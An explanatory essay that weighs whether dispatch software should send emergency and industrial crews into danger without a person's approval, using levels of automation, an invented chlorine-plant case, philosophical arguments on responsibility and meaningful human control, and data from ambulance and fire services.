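# Should AI be allowed to send people into danger without human approval?

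## How software sends people into danger

Dispatch means choosing people for a task and ordering them to its location. Police control rooms dispatch officers to shootings, fire services dispatch engines to burning warehouses, and gas and power companies dispatch field crews to leaks and fallen lines. Some of these orders are *orders into danger*, meaning that they expose the people who receive them to a serious risk of injury or death. For a long time, a person with a telephone and a radio did all of this work. Software now does much of the work that leads up to the order, and it can also issue the order without a person approving it first, which is *automatic dispatch*. The question is whether anyone should permit automatic dispatch for orders into danger.

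In American emergency control rooms, a person normally still gives the order. Ramos, a police chief, writes in *Governing AI in emergency communications* that the core model has hardly changed since the 1980s: someone answers the call, types it into a system, sets the priority and sends an officer. He thinks the AI dispatcher is still in the future, but closer than many people think. COMPASS Idaho's regional specification, *Emergency Dispatch Functional Area*, also requires vehicles to go to verified emergencies "under center personnel control".

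AI is starting to be used for the tasks around that person. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of 911 centres, the control rooms behind the American emergency number, were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals who answered the survey wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. The 42% is a loose measure of use because it counts centres still evaluating a product along with those that run one every night.

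### The steps of a dispatch

There are seven steps between the first sign of trouble and the crew's return: detect the event, classify it, rank it against other events, choose the people, give the order, update them as the facts change, and call them back. *Unified CAD Functional Requirements* (APCO International and IJIS Institute, 2012) describes much of what software does at these steps. It lists more than 130 functions for *computer-aided dispatch*, the software that control rooms use to log incidents, track units and propose or send them. The list covers what such a system could contain, which is more than most control rooms need. Because it is fourteen years old, it also shows how much of dispatch runs on tables and rules without machine learning.

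Control rooms used to learn of emergencies by telephone. In a March 2025 overview, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, described how they also use audio sensors that detect gunshots, wildfire sensors that can send thermal images, and live transcription that flags emergency keywords. At an industrial site, the first report often comes from an instrument, such as a gas detector or a pressure gauge, before anyone has seen anything.

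To classify the event, the call-taker picks an incident type from a list. In the scheme that APCO International and IJIS Institute describe, each type typically carries a default priority and a response plan, which sets how many units of which kinds should go. A wrong type therefore sends the wrong people, with the wrong idea of what they will meet. Police1's *How this AI assistant can create situational clarity*, an article that the vendor Prepared by Axon sponsored, recounts a case from Lowell, Massachusetts, in 1995. A girl was whispering into the phone because a gunman was still in the house. The call-taker never caught the word "shooting", and officers set out for what they took to be an injured child. They found the girl shot in the face and her three siblings dead. Nobody in that control room knowingly gave an order into danger. (The vendor tells the story to promote software that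 might have caught the word. It is just as good a warning about software that assigns the type and gets it wrong.)

How emergency calls are ranked determines who waits. Software already handles some calls alone, mostly by concluding that nobody needs to be sent. NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, a set of case studies from the US telecommunications agency, reports that 9,635 calls reached an AI system in Monterey County, California, in April 2024. The system resolved 2,920 of them, all non-emergencies or requests for information, without a call-taker. CISA later reported that software handled up to 40% of calls on the administrative lines in Jefferson County, Colorado. Neither figure shows how many of those calls the software should have passed to a person.

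Esri's *Geospatial Computer-Aided Dispatch*, a white paper from a maker of mapping software, describes a rules engine that recommends a unit to the dispatcher based on the call type, unit type and response area. IEEE Public Safety's *AI-assisted Dispatch Systems for Optimal Resource Allocation in Emergencies*, a general overview with a promotional tone, says newer products can also weigh traffic, weather and workload. Scheduling software for industrial field crews similarly chooses workers based on their qualifications, distance and the hours left in their shifts. In industry, hazardous work also requires a *permit to work*, a signed document, before it can begin. A company that lets software send a crew therefore still needs a separate approval before the work starts, unless it lets the same software issue the permit.

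Software can send an order as a voice on the radio, a message on a vehicle's screen or a tone in a fire station. Some software already alerts people directly, as the CBS News report *AI-powered 911 technology changing emergency response across metro Atlanta* describes. RapidSOS, a platform in several Georgia control rooms, can alert certified first-aiders and other trained responders near an emergency before the ambulance arrives. A volunteer who gets an alert can choose whether to go, but an employee who gets an order mostly can't.

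The software keeps working after the order. New facts can change the incident's type and priority. The 2012 catalogue calls for the system to notify crews in the field of such changes, redirect units to more urgent incidents using the agency's criteria, and close an incident automatically once no units are assigned to it.

A person who approves the order at the fifth step is also approving the output of the first four. If the software has recorded a shooting as an injured child, that person approves the order believing it is a response to an injured child.

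### Four levels of automation

When software sends people into danger, the amount of human control varies. Todd O'Hara, a pilot and the chief executive of TracPlus, divides it into four levels in the company's paper on aerial firefighting, *AI Makes the Call. Who Answers For It?* (2026).

1. The system informs. It shows data, and people make every decision themselves.
2. The system recommends. A model of the fire's spread suggests where to put a crew, or a dispatch tool ranks the options. A person decides, but the software now shapes which options that person sees, and in what order.
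3. The system acts unless someone stops it. Notifications go out and resources move by default, and the person's job is to watch and override.
4. The system acts within a window in which nobody has a practical chance of stopping it.

O'Hara calls the fourth level rare in wildland firefighting, though less rare than two years ago, and gives no figures for either.

O'Hara credits the scale to automation researchers without naming any. The usual early reference is Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviews how people control remote undersea vehicles at different degrees of automation. That setting involved only an operator and a machine, and the machine went into the dangerous place. In dispatch, the operator and the software both stay in the control room while a separate crew takes the risk. O'Hara's scale still grades only the operator's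 control against the system's and leaves out the crew.

The most important distinction is between the second level and the third. At the second, a named person must say yes before the order goes out. This is *human approval*, the strict sense of "human in the loop". At the third, the order goes out unless a person stops it, which is *human veto*, or "human on the loop". The two can look nearly identical on a screen, with the same map, the same proposed crew and one button. But if nobody presses the button, the crew stays at the station under approval and goes out under veto. A supervisor who is busy, asleep or out of the room can therefore leave a victim waiting too long for help under approval, or let a crew go somewhere that no person meant to send it under veto.

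TracPlus also claims that agencies often work at a higher level than they have formally chosen. O'Hara thinks most agencies would place themselves at the second level if asked. He says an agency is probably above its chosen level if it is unsure of the answer to any of three questions. How often does anyone check a recommendation against independent judgement late in a long shift? Would the operators know at once if a sensor failed? Could the agency reconstruct afterwards what the software recommended at a given moment, and why?

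The mechanism is believable because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it (*automation bias*), and an approver who always says yes adds little but delay. But O'Hara gives no count of agencies, and his third question is a weak test, since an agency can keep poor records and still employ dispatchers who think hard about every recommendation. TracPlus also sells data systems. It calls itself a data company rather than an AI company, has 638 customers in 44 countries, and proposes a remedy close to what it sells, a complete operational record that the agency owns. The claim may still be true, but it is an informed suspicion rather than a finding.

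### A chlorine alarm, four ways

An invented case makes the levels easier to compare. A water plant disinfects its water with chlorine, a toxic gas heavier than air, and keeps the cylinders in a closed storage room. At 2:10 a.m., the gas detector in that room goes off. Four people are on shift. Three reach the assembly point, and the fourth does not answer her radio. The badge log shows she entered the storage room eleven minutes earlier. Two of the three have breathing apparatus and the training to use it. The nearest fire crew with chemical suits is fifteen minutes away. The supervisor, who covers several plants, is in a control room in another town. The decision is whether the two with breathing apparatus should go in.

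| Level | What the software does | What the supervisor knows | How long he has | Who can still stop the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Informs | Shows the gas reading and the badge log | The screen, plus whatever he learns by phoning the plant | As long as he takes, at the missing worker's expense | The supervisor, by giving no order; the two workers |
| 2. Recommends | Proposes sending the two in by the north door, and waits | The proposal, the reasons on the screen, and anything he stops to check | No countdown, but a proposal that presses for an answer | The supervisor, by not saying yes; the two workers |
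| 3. Acts unless stopped | Sends the order to both radios after 30 seconds | As much as he can read in 30 seconds, if he is at his desk | 30 seconds | The supervisor until the time runs out, and afterwards only by recalling them; the two workers |
| 4. Acts with no practical chance of stopping it | Sends the order together with the alarm | Nothing, until he sees that the order has gone | None | The two workers; the supervisor only by recalling them |

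Now suppose that the badge reader has been failing to record exits since midnight. The missing worker may be on the storage room floor, or she may be asleep in her car. Some rough arithmetic (the numbers are as invented as the plant) shows how much hangs on this. Let *p* be the chance that she is inside and alive, *s* the chance that going in now saves her when waiting for the fire crew would not, and *r* each rescuer's chance of dying. Counting lives alone, the entry is worth making when *p* × *s* is greater than 2*r*. With *p* at 0.5, *s* at 0.4 and *r* at 0.05, the entry saves 0.2 lives on average and costs 0.1. If the faulty reader brings *p* down to 0.2, the entry saves 0.08 lives and still costs 0.1. One fact about a badge reader has reversed the answer. (Whether anyone should order two people through a door on arithmetic like this is a separate dispute.)

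At the first level the supervisor has a fair chance of learning that fact, because he has to phone the plant anyway and somebody there may mention that the reader has been malfunctioning all night. At the second he learns it only if the screen shows the fault or he thinks to ask. TracPlus argues persuasively that a system running on degraded inputs produces outputs that look the same as its good ones. At the third level he has half a minute, which is too short for the phone call, so he must decide whether to press the button without the information he needs.

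The boundary between the third level and the fourth also shifts with the supervisor's workload. A supervisor who is watching only this plant has a real chance to veto within thirty seconds. If he is already on the phone to the fire service, or has alarms at two other plants, he has no practical chance to intervene, and the system has moved from the third level to the fourth without anyone changing a setting. This is probably the best argument for O'Hara's claim about agencies, and it applies even when everyone acts in good faith and management is careful.

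The two workers appear in the last column of every row, but they can use that power sensibly only if somebody has told them about the badge reader too.

### Sending in and pulling out

The same detector could trigger an order to leave, and the case for letting software give that order without approval is much stronger than for an order to enter. A false alarm that triggers an automatic evacuation stops work at the plant for an hour. If the gas is real and the badge log is wrong, an automatic order to enter can kill two people searching an empty room. Waiting for approval also keeps people who need to leave breathing the gas, while those waiting to enter aren't exposed to it.

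A single rule for both kinds of order therefore makes little sense. A plant can let the siren sound without human approval but require a named person's approval before anyone opens the storage room door.

False withdrawals do more than waste time. After repeated false sirens, people walk out more slowly or stay where they are. The way out can also be dangerous. Chlorine settles low and drifts with the wind, so an evacuation message that names the wrong gate can send the whole shift into the cloud. Redirecting a crew combines a withdrawal with an order to enter, because the software takes help away from one caller and sends the crew into whatever hazards are at the next address. A redirect should be classed as an order to enter because the crew bears the new risk.

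The serious exception is when someone needs rescue. Suppose the two workers have gone in, the gas reading climbs, and the software calls them out when they are three metres from their colleague. The recall protects the workers but may abandon their colleague. Whoever orders it needs to know what the workers can see, which a gas detector cannot show.

A scheme that NTIA describes for handling emergency calls after a large structural collapse has the same weakness. When calls surge, the system finds the area producing most of them and sends callers there to a recorded message with safety instructions and evacuation procedures, while callers from elsewhere reach a live call-taker. This is a quick and sensible way to handle most callers inside the area, who are reporting the same collapse and can walk away from it. But a caller trapped under the rubble would also hear the recording telling her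 to leave, unless the system gives her a way to reach a person.

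## The view that a person must approve every order into danger

On this view, software may detect a gas leak, rank emergency calls and propose a crew, but nobody goes until a named person has approved the order. The power to veto isn't enough, because the software could then send the crew whenever nobody objected. The requirement covers orders to enter a dangerous place or to move from one danger to another, but it can let software sound an evacuation siren without approval.

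The most obvious argument for this view is that a person will catch the software's mistakes. That argument depends on whether people or software make more mistakes, so it weakens as the software improves. Philosophers have looked for stronger arguments, and four are relevant here, those from responsibility, reasons, consent and control. The arguments from responsibility and reasons would apply even if software sent fewer crews to their deaths than human dispatchers do. Most of this work concerns weapons that choose their own targets. Killing an enemy is very different from sending an employee to a gas leak, so each argument needs checking to see how much of it still applies.

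### Someone must answer for the order

1. Nobody may order a person into serious danger unless someone can justly answer for the order.
2. A person can justly answer for an order only if he or she had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose otherwise.
3. When software that learns issues an order on its own, no person has that control, and the software cannot answer for anything.
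4. So software that learns may not issue orders into danger on its own.

The second and third premises draw on *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004), which argues that a machine's manual ordinarily determines who is responsible for it. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. For example, you are at fault if your candle burns the house down, but the maker is at fault if it explodes. A machine that learns as it works fits neither case. Matthias imagines a self-adjusting lift that keeps an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The operator gave no bad command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the wait because the lift had changed its own settings to suit the building's traffic. Nobody had enough control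 over the machine's action to be blamed fairly, which Matthias calls a *responsibility gap*.

Matthias's examples are civilian, so they apply easily to a dispatch system that keeps learning from its own incident records, but they don't apply to all dispatch software. A rule-based system sends two fire engines to a warehouse fire because somebody wrote that into the response plan, and anyone can find that line and ask who approved it. Matthias notes that people can inspect and correct such systems. A model that a vendor trains once and then freezes falls in between. Nobody can tell from its internal numbers why it made a decision, but an agency can test it on a thousand old incidents before using it. The third premise is therefore true of some automatic dispatch systems but not of many others.

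Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, defends the first premise with a hypothetical war crime in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He asks who should stand trial. The programmers may have warned the buyer that this could happen, and in any case they could not predict what an autonomous system would choose. The commanding officer sent the aircraft but did not pick the target. Punishing the machine would make no sense, because punishment requires something that can suffer in a way that moves us. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He thinks the least we owe an enemy is that someone accepts responsibility for his death, and that his relatives are entitled to know who killed him and why.

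The premise is, if anything, stronger for employees. A fire service owes its firefighters much more than an army owes the other side, and a firefighter's widow has at least as good a claim to an explanation as an enemy soldier's. But Sparrow's machine is designed to kill, while a dispatch system sends a crew into a danger that everyone hopes they will escape unharmed. The crew are also trained adults who can judge the danger when they arrive and stop. And people accept some losses for which nobody is to blame. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute signal delay. He says that nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. That is harder to accept when a paramedic dies.

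Champagne and Tonkens raise the most practical objection in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but they think a person of high enough standing could accept that responsibility in advance, as a kind of "blank check". A fire chief could sign a statement accepting responsibility for every order the system gives. Chiefs already do something similar when they adopt a response plan, under which engines go to fires the chiefs will never hear about.

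A defender of human approval can reply that the chief's signature tells the widow who is responsible but little else, because nobody considered whether to send this crew into this building. The chief would also take the blame for an order she could neither foresee nor stop, which is the unfairness Sparrow worried about. Volunteering to take the blame doesn't give her any more control. This reply is convincing for unusual orders, but much less so for routine kitchen fires, where a chief who has tested the system knows quite well what it will do.

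Another objection is that machines might be proper subjects of punishment, a possibility that The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers. Even if they are, punishing a dispatch system would not help a family that wants to know why a crew went into a collapsing warehouse.

None of the three premises depends on an error rate. Even if the software halved the number of crews who die, the argument would still apply to the remaining deaths, because nobody could be held responsible for them.

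Sparrow and Matthias both doubt that human approval solves the problem. Sparrow accepts that it avoids the problem in the short to medium term. But he describes a fighter pilot who decides whether to fire by looking at a display where a computer has already sorted friends from foes. If the computer sorted them wrongly, it is unclear whether we can still hold the pilot responsible. The supervisor at the chlorine plant is in the same position when he approves an entry based on a faulty badge log. Under the responsibility argument, then, his approval is enough only if he could have found out that the log was wrong.

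Matthias calls having a human expert check a machine's output a trivial solution. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, and he argues that nobody would need the machine if an expert came with each one. This argument applies less well to a control room, where the expert is already on duty and the agency buys the software because she is handling six incidents at once. She can give her full attention to only some orders, which is a reason to require her approval only for the dangerous ones.

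### The order should come from someone who understands it

1. An order into danger asks a person to risk his or her life, and whoever gives it should give it for the reasons that justify it.
2. Only someone who can grasp those reasons can act for them.
3. Software can produce the same orders that good reasons would produce, but it does not grasp the reasons.
4. So an order from software fails the person who receives it, even when it is the right order.

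Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser originally made this argument about weapons. They wanted an objection that better technology could not remove and that would not also apply to driverless cars. The blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains their reasoning.

Their first attempt was that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules, and that a computer needs such a list. The post's author replied that machine learning lets a system infer principles from sample cases without anyone writing them down. That reply looks better now than it did in 2015. Today's language models learn from enormous numbers of examples, so a premise about step-by-step instructions describes an older kind of software. (Whether what they learn amounts to moral judgement is still open.)

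Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second attempt, the argument from reasons, doesn't depend on how the software works. It starts from three mistakes a system can make, which are getting the facts wrong, carrying out a sound decision badly, and failing to be guided by the right moral judgement. They concede that machines may do better than people on the first two, but say that a machine would still not be acting for the right moral reasons, however often it got the right result.

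The blog post compares a hypothetical human soldier with sound moral judgement, who attacks the wrong target 20% of the time, with a machine that has no moral judgement and does so 5% of the time. If those error rates applied to a control room that gives 1,000 orders into danger, human dispatchers would send crews where they should not go 200 times, and software would do so 50 times. Anyone who insists on human dispatchers because they understand what they are asking would have to justify the 150 extra bad orders to the crews who receive them.

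Purves, Jenkins and Strawser treat the lack of right reasons as a strong objection that never goes away but that other considerations can outweigh, including a large enough reduction in mistakes. So the objection still applies when the software makes fewer errors, but only as one consideration among others. It can support a presumption in favour of human approval, but on its own it can't justify requiring approval for every order.

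The argument is also somewhat weaker when applied to civilian work. It relies on just war theory, which requires those who fight to have right intentions, and a gas company has no such doctrine. Ordinary morality has a similar requirement. A supervisor who sends a man into a tank because he dislikes him wrongs the man, even if the man is the best choice. But that supervisor has a bad reason, while the software has no malice, and being sent into danger by something that has no reasons is probably less insulting than being sent for a bad one.

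Human dispatchers don't always act for good reasons either. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, makes this point about soldiers and argues that deploying autonomous weapons can be morally preferable. A dispatcher near the end of a night shift may approve sending a crew just to clear her queue. She is at least capable of doing better, and her employer can give her fewer incidents or a longer break. This supports having an attentive person approve each order, but the rule would still be met if the approver were tired.

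A related dispute is about respect. Sparrow argues in *Robots and Respect* that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for the enemy, or even convey disrespect. A 2016 response with the same main title argues that the difference between these and accepted weapons is illusory. A similar objection applies to anyone who extends Sparrow's argument to dispatch. Firefighters have long been sent out by a tone in the station, and the station may have been chosen from a table. If an automatic order is disrespectful because no mind chose who would receive it, some ordinary station alerts are disrespectful too. The best answer is that somebody usually heard the caller before the tone sounded, and the crew can ask that person what the caller said.

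### Consent to a command

1. People who take dangerous jobs accept serious risks only under a command they can question.
2. To question a command, they need someone who can hear what they see, give reasons and change the order.
3. Automatic dispatch provides no such person before the order goes out.
4. So their consent does not cover its orders.

The closest philosophical source is *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins. They say critics of autonomous weapons have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a human or a machine kills a soldier. They answer that soldiers on each side cede their right not to be targeted, but only to other human agents.

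This argument applies to firefighters by analogy at most, since soldiers make their concession to an enemy and firefighters make theirs to an employer. But it suits firefighters better in one respect. Soldiers never signed anything with the other side, so the philosopher has to infer their agreement from the practice of war. A firefighter signed a contract, took an oath or at least attended training, and can say what she thought she was agreeing to.

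But employers can change contracts. A fire service could tell recruits that software will send them to fires without anyone's approval, and hire only those who accept. Its new firefighters would then have consented, so the argument would protect only those hired under the old terms.

There are two replies. The first is that a person who needs the job has little choice, and that nobody can agree to a risk the employer cannot describe. This has some force, but it also applies to many human commanders. The second is that the power to question an order matters more than the original agreement. A crew that reports a hot door or a second gunman needs the order to change, and needs to know that somebody has understood. Software can also take in such a report, and may be able to explain the order and revise it. If it does this reliably, the consent argument requires only that the crew can reach someone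 with the authority to overrule the software, not that a person approve each order in advance.

Consent also explains why nobody needs to approve each automatic alert for volunteers' sake, since they can stay at home. Employees' power to refuse an order is a separate safeguard with its own problems, and it doesn't remove their need for good orders.

Of the four arguments, this one gives the weakest support for requiring a person to approve every order. It better supports telling people, before they take the job, how they will be sent into danger.

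### What counts as control

1. Where lives are at stake, people must control the systems they use, in a sense strong enough for them to bear responsibility.
2. That kind of control requires the system to respond to human reasons and its actions to be traceable to a person who understands it.
3. An order that nobody approved fails at least one of these conditions.
4. So a person must approve the order.

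The second premise comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). "Meaningful human control" began as a slogan in the debate on autonomous weapons, and nearly everyone liked it before anyone had defined it precisely. The paper defines it by two necessary conditions and extends it to civilian activities that put life or physical integrity at risk, such as automated driving. Dispatch fits that extension fairly easily.

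They call the first condition *tracking*. It borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which asks how a belief would change if the facts were different. Let P be "the missing worker is in the storage room". A system tracks P if both of these hold:

- if P were true, the system would report P;
- if P were false, the system would not report P.

The chlorine plant's software, with its faulty badge reader, passes the first test but fails the second, because it would report the worker inside even if she had left. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It classified the familiar photographs correctly but would have called any husky in the snow a wolf.

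Tracking also has a moral half, which requires the system to change what it does when the relevant human reasons change. If the people responsible decide that a ten per cent chance of saving someone no longer justifies sending two rescuers, the system's proposals must change too.

The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in the system's design or use must understand both what the system can do, including its possible effects, and that others may legitimately hold him or her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an organisation of good people can fail to meet this condition. The programmers know the system's limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility for its use. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the system. The same could easily happen with a vendor who knows that the model does badly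 on industrial sites and a fire chief who knows only that she is responsible for using it.

The approval view's third premise is a problem because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the view's best source, reject it. They argue that control does not have to come from a person close to the event in space and time. In the case of weapons, they side in principle with the position that a proper targeting procedure before deployment can be enough, over the position that a human must decide shortly before each attack. However, they doubt that today's commanders understand autonomous weapons well enough to rely on such a procedure. They also deny that being "in the loop" is sufficient for control, since a person whose job is to press a button when a light comes on controls very little.

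Approving each order is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A fire chief who has tested a system on kitchen fires, learned where it fails and restricted it to those fires may control its orders better than a supervisor in another town who approves each one after nine seconds.

This is the most serious objection to the view. The reply has to be that a procedure set up in advance works while events stay within the conditions its designers imagined, and emergencies often fall outside them. A caller may whisper, for example, or a badge reader may break at midnight. Only someone looking at the case at the time can notice that the system is operating outside the conditions in which people tested it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue along similar lines that operators must check whether a system allows them to do what they ought to do, and that designers must make that check possible.

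The reply works when the supervisor has the time and the means to check an order. In aviation, where two aircraft may be seconds apart, pilots defer to the collision-avoidance system by default, although they can override it. Dispatch decisions are rarely that urgent, but a supervisor with half a minute and one screen also has little chance to check an order. The reply also leaves room for narrow exceptions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest keeping automated vehicles under control by giving them separate lanes, away from the pedestrians and cyclists they handle badly. An agency could similarly let the software dispatch alone for a short list of incident types.

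### The signature in industry

Industry has long used a demanding form of human approval. For example, a permit to enter a confined space requires the approver to do more than agree. A confined space is somewhere like a tank, sewer or silo that is hard to get out of and where the air may be deadly.

Suppose a worker at the chlorine plant needs to go inside an empty tank for a routine inspection. Someone first tests the air in the tank and writes the readings on the permit. The permit names an attendant, who stays outside, keeps track of who is in the tank and raises the alarm if something goes wrong. It also records how a rescue would happen and who would carry it out. Nobody goes in until the entry supervisor has checked all this and signed. If the readings change or the work ends, the supervisor cancels the permit, everyone comes out, and a new permit is needed to go back in.

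This procedure meets several of the objections above. The supervisor's name is on the order, as the argument from responsibility requires, and she has the air readings in front of her when she signs. The worker inside has somebody to talk to. The order can also be cancelled if conditions change after she signs, which a single click on a dispatch screen does not allow.

The attendant's instruction to stay outside is probably the hardest part to follow. A person who sees a colleague collapse wants to go in, but the same bad air can overcome them too. The permit is meant to ensure that the rescue is planned in advance, when nobody is frightened. The storage room has no permit, so when a worker is missing at 2:10 a.m., the supervisor has only minutes to plan the rescue.

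Software can help with a permit without giving the order. It can copy the readings from the instruments, check that the attendant has the right training and reject an incomplete form. But it can also make signing so easy that the supervisor stops reading the permit.

A signature system can fail even when everyone reads what they sign. Suppose a day-shift fitter at the plant takes a safety valve off the spare pump and closes the open pipe with a temporary cover. His permit goes into a tray in the maintenance office. That night the main pump stops, and the night supervisor looks for the spare pump's paperwork in the control room. He finds a permit for a routine service that never began, cancels it correctly and orders the spare pump started. Chlorine escapes past the cover. Both permits were in order and both signatures were honest, but no one had compared the two permits. Software would have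 done better here, because a database can easily match every open permit for the same pump. Someone who holds the approval view can accept that help, as long as a person still decides whether to start the pump.

Some people in industrial safety distrust AI but don't call for a human approver. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, a trade-press opinion piece, argues that AI may steer a warehouse robot but that a separate layer with fixed, verifiable logic must stop it before it hits someone. That is sensible for a stop, since waiting for human approval would defeat the purpose. But fixed logic can miss hazards too. The article describes a 2018 accident at a New Jersey fulfilment centre in which a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital, because the safety system did not account for what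 the robot was carrying.

The two traditions combine well for orders into danger. A fixed rule can block entry whenever the gas reading is above a limit, even if the AI proposes it and the supervisor wants it. Below the limit, a person still has to decide whether to allow entry.

### Who holds the view in emergency response

The Policing Project, which advises policymakers on policing, states this view most clearly. In its guidance on AI in 911 centres, it writes that "Humans, not AI tools, should always make the final decision" on whether to send alternative responders, such as mental health specialists, who go to some calls in place of the police. Denver's STAR programme, for instance, sends behavioural health professionals and paramedics to people in distress. It has tested software on past calls to find ones the programme could have taken.

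The Policing Project is worried mainly about the people responders are sent to, who may get armed officers when they need a nurse. It does not discuss danger to crews, but its rule affects them too. If the software misses a mention of a knife and nobody checks, it sends an unarmed health worker to a call involving a knife. Because the rule says "always", it requires human approval in the strict sense for one kind of dispatch. The Policing Project also asks for training, so that control-room staff can oversee the software effectively, and for pilot programmes before any live use.

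*The AI Danger In the Making* (2026) takes a related position that covers more uses of AI but sets a looser rule. This statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), whose members study how people work with machines, urges the US Congress to prohibit AI in critical applications, including defence, aviation, healthcare and power systems, unless it meets certain conditions. The AI must "be ultimately accountable to human decision makers", and developers must test it carefully in the setting where people will use it. An agency could arguably meet those conditions by giving a person a veto, or by having a chief review the orders every morning. So HFES supports human authority over the system without asking that a person approve each order.

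In emergency response, support for this view probably comes mostly from habit, and specifications such as Idaho's describe what control rooms already do. Some vendors also require a person's approval, for their own reasons. Such a habit can last for decades and then end with one software update, particularly if the new default is to send the order when a countdown ends and nobody has recorded why the old software required approval.

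## The view that software may send people when it does better

On this view, an agency should judge an order that sends people into danger by its effects on people. If software measurably does better than the dispatchers who would otherwise give the order, the agency may let it send crews without anyone's approval, and more people die under a rule that forbids this. The software only has to do better than a particular control room on a particular type of call, so the view can permit automatic dispatch for house fires in a city and forbid it for chemical leaks there.

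The first argument for this view is that waiting for approval can do harm. When someone's heart has stopped, the chance of saving them falls with every minute without resuscitation, and a fire that fills one room now may fill the whole floor by the time an engine arrives. Approving a proposal takes a second, but the dispatcher may be on the radio to another crew when it appears, and then it has to wait until she is free. If she goes on to approve every proposal, she has only made callers wait longer. This argument is hard to answer because it holds even if the software is no better than she is. But it assumes she never refuses a proposal, and one refusal that saves a crew could justify a great many short waits.

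People also make mistakes, like the call-taker in Lowell who missed the word "shooting". South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how London's controllers worked on paper. A call-taker wrote the details on a form and found the address in a map book. A conveyor belt carried the form to a colleague, who looked for duplicates and passed it to an allocator, who chose an ambulance using handwritten notes. A dispatcher then telephoned the station. National standards allowed three minutes for the whole process. Staff relied on memory to notice when two calls were about the same accident. The inquiry team thought software could get an ambulance moving in under a minute in simple cases. The team was investigating the collapse of a computer system that managers had bought to replace the paper, so its support for automation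 is more credible than a vendor's.

Another argument for letting software send people is that control rooms are short of staff. OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), a statement from the agency that runs the city's emergency line, says that every American 911 centre faces tighter budgets and has difficulty keeping a full staff. OPCD gives no vacancy figure, and it was defending its own software. Short staffing is also a reason for caution, because an understaffed control room has fewer people free to notice when the software goes wrong.

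"Better" needs a definition too, because automatic dispatch affects both the people waiting for help and the crews sent to them. The simplest version of the view permits automatic dispatch whenever it lowers total deaths, counting both callers who die because help came late or never came and crew members who die on calls. Suppose a fire service has 40 such caller deaths and 2 crew deaths in a year, and software changes these to 34 and 4. The total falls from 42 to 38, but crew deaths double, and firefighters could reasonably say that the software does worse. A stricter version forbids any increase in crew deaths. A defender can accept this limit and give up little, because sending the same crew to the same fire twenty seconds earlier needn't put them in more danger. The harder problem is that agencies mostly measure how quickly they act, not how many callers or crew members die.

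### Ambulances that software already sends

Software already dispatches some ambulances in England. Under South East Coast Ambulance Service's *Dispatch Standard Operating Procedure* (2026), software allocates a vehicle to each Category 1 call, the category for immediate threats to life. The dispatcher reviews that choice and amends it if necessary. This is the third level on O'Hara's scale, where the system acts unless someone stops it.

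Under SECAmb's rule for Category 1 calls, the nearest available vehicle goes, whatever its type, and an ambulance with a crew of two follows if the first vehicle isn't one. The rule covers specialists such as critical care paramedics and the Hazardous Area Response Team. However, SECAmb has switched off automatic allocation for the team leaders on duty, so a person has to decide to send them. Since the software follows a written rule, Matthias's responsibility gap hardly arises.

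The trigger is what the caller says in the first moments of the call. NHS England (2017) recommended that every ambulance service ask three questions before the full assessment. It also recommended that services using the NHS Pathways assessment software adopt Nature of Call, a system that identifies very early the highest-priority calls, particularly cardiac arrests.

NHS England's *Operational productivity and performance NHS Ambulance Trusts* (2019) said that services had still not fully introduced automatic dispatch across England, twelve years after it was shown to save valuable seconds in responses to cardiac arrest. NHS England's *Call Triage and Dispatch* (2024), a specification for dispatch software, says the system should automatically send the nearest available ambulance to Category 2 calls as well.

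That would be a large expansion. The NHS Alliance (2026) counted 832,089 ambulance incidents in England in May 2026, of which 82,666 were Category 1 and 407,809 were Category 2. Automatic dispatch for Category 1 alone covers about one incident in ten, while both categories together make up nearly six in ten. (A specification lists what a product should be able to do, so it doesn't show how many services have turned the function on.)

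CONFIRE, an American fire and ambulance dispatch agency, began expanding automatic dispatch in June 2021 and has measured the time saved. It grades medical calls from Alpha, the least urgent, to Echo, the most urgent. The table shows the time between a call entering the dispatch queue and the first crew getting the alert.

| Type of call | Who sent the crew after the change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
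| Echo | Software | 24 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Delta | Software | 28 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Charlie | Software, from mid-November 2021 | 27 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Bravo | Dispatchers | 27 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Alpha | Dispatchers | 31 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Fire and rescue | Dispatchers | 40 seconds | 45 seconds |

CONFIRE compared its own figures from before and after the change, without a control group. But the calls that dispatchers still handled by hand serve as a rough control, and those got no faster, so the software probably caused most of the drop. The agency left out calls that took more than five minutes to process, which it attributes to problems such as language barriers, lost connections and missing addresses. A person is likely to be most useful on those calls.

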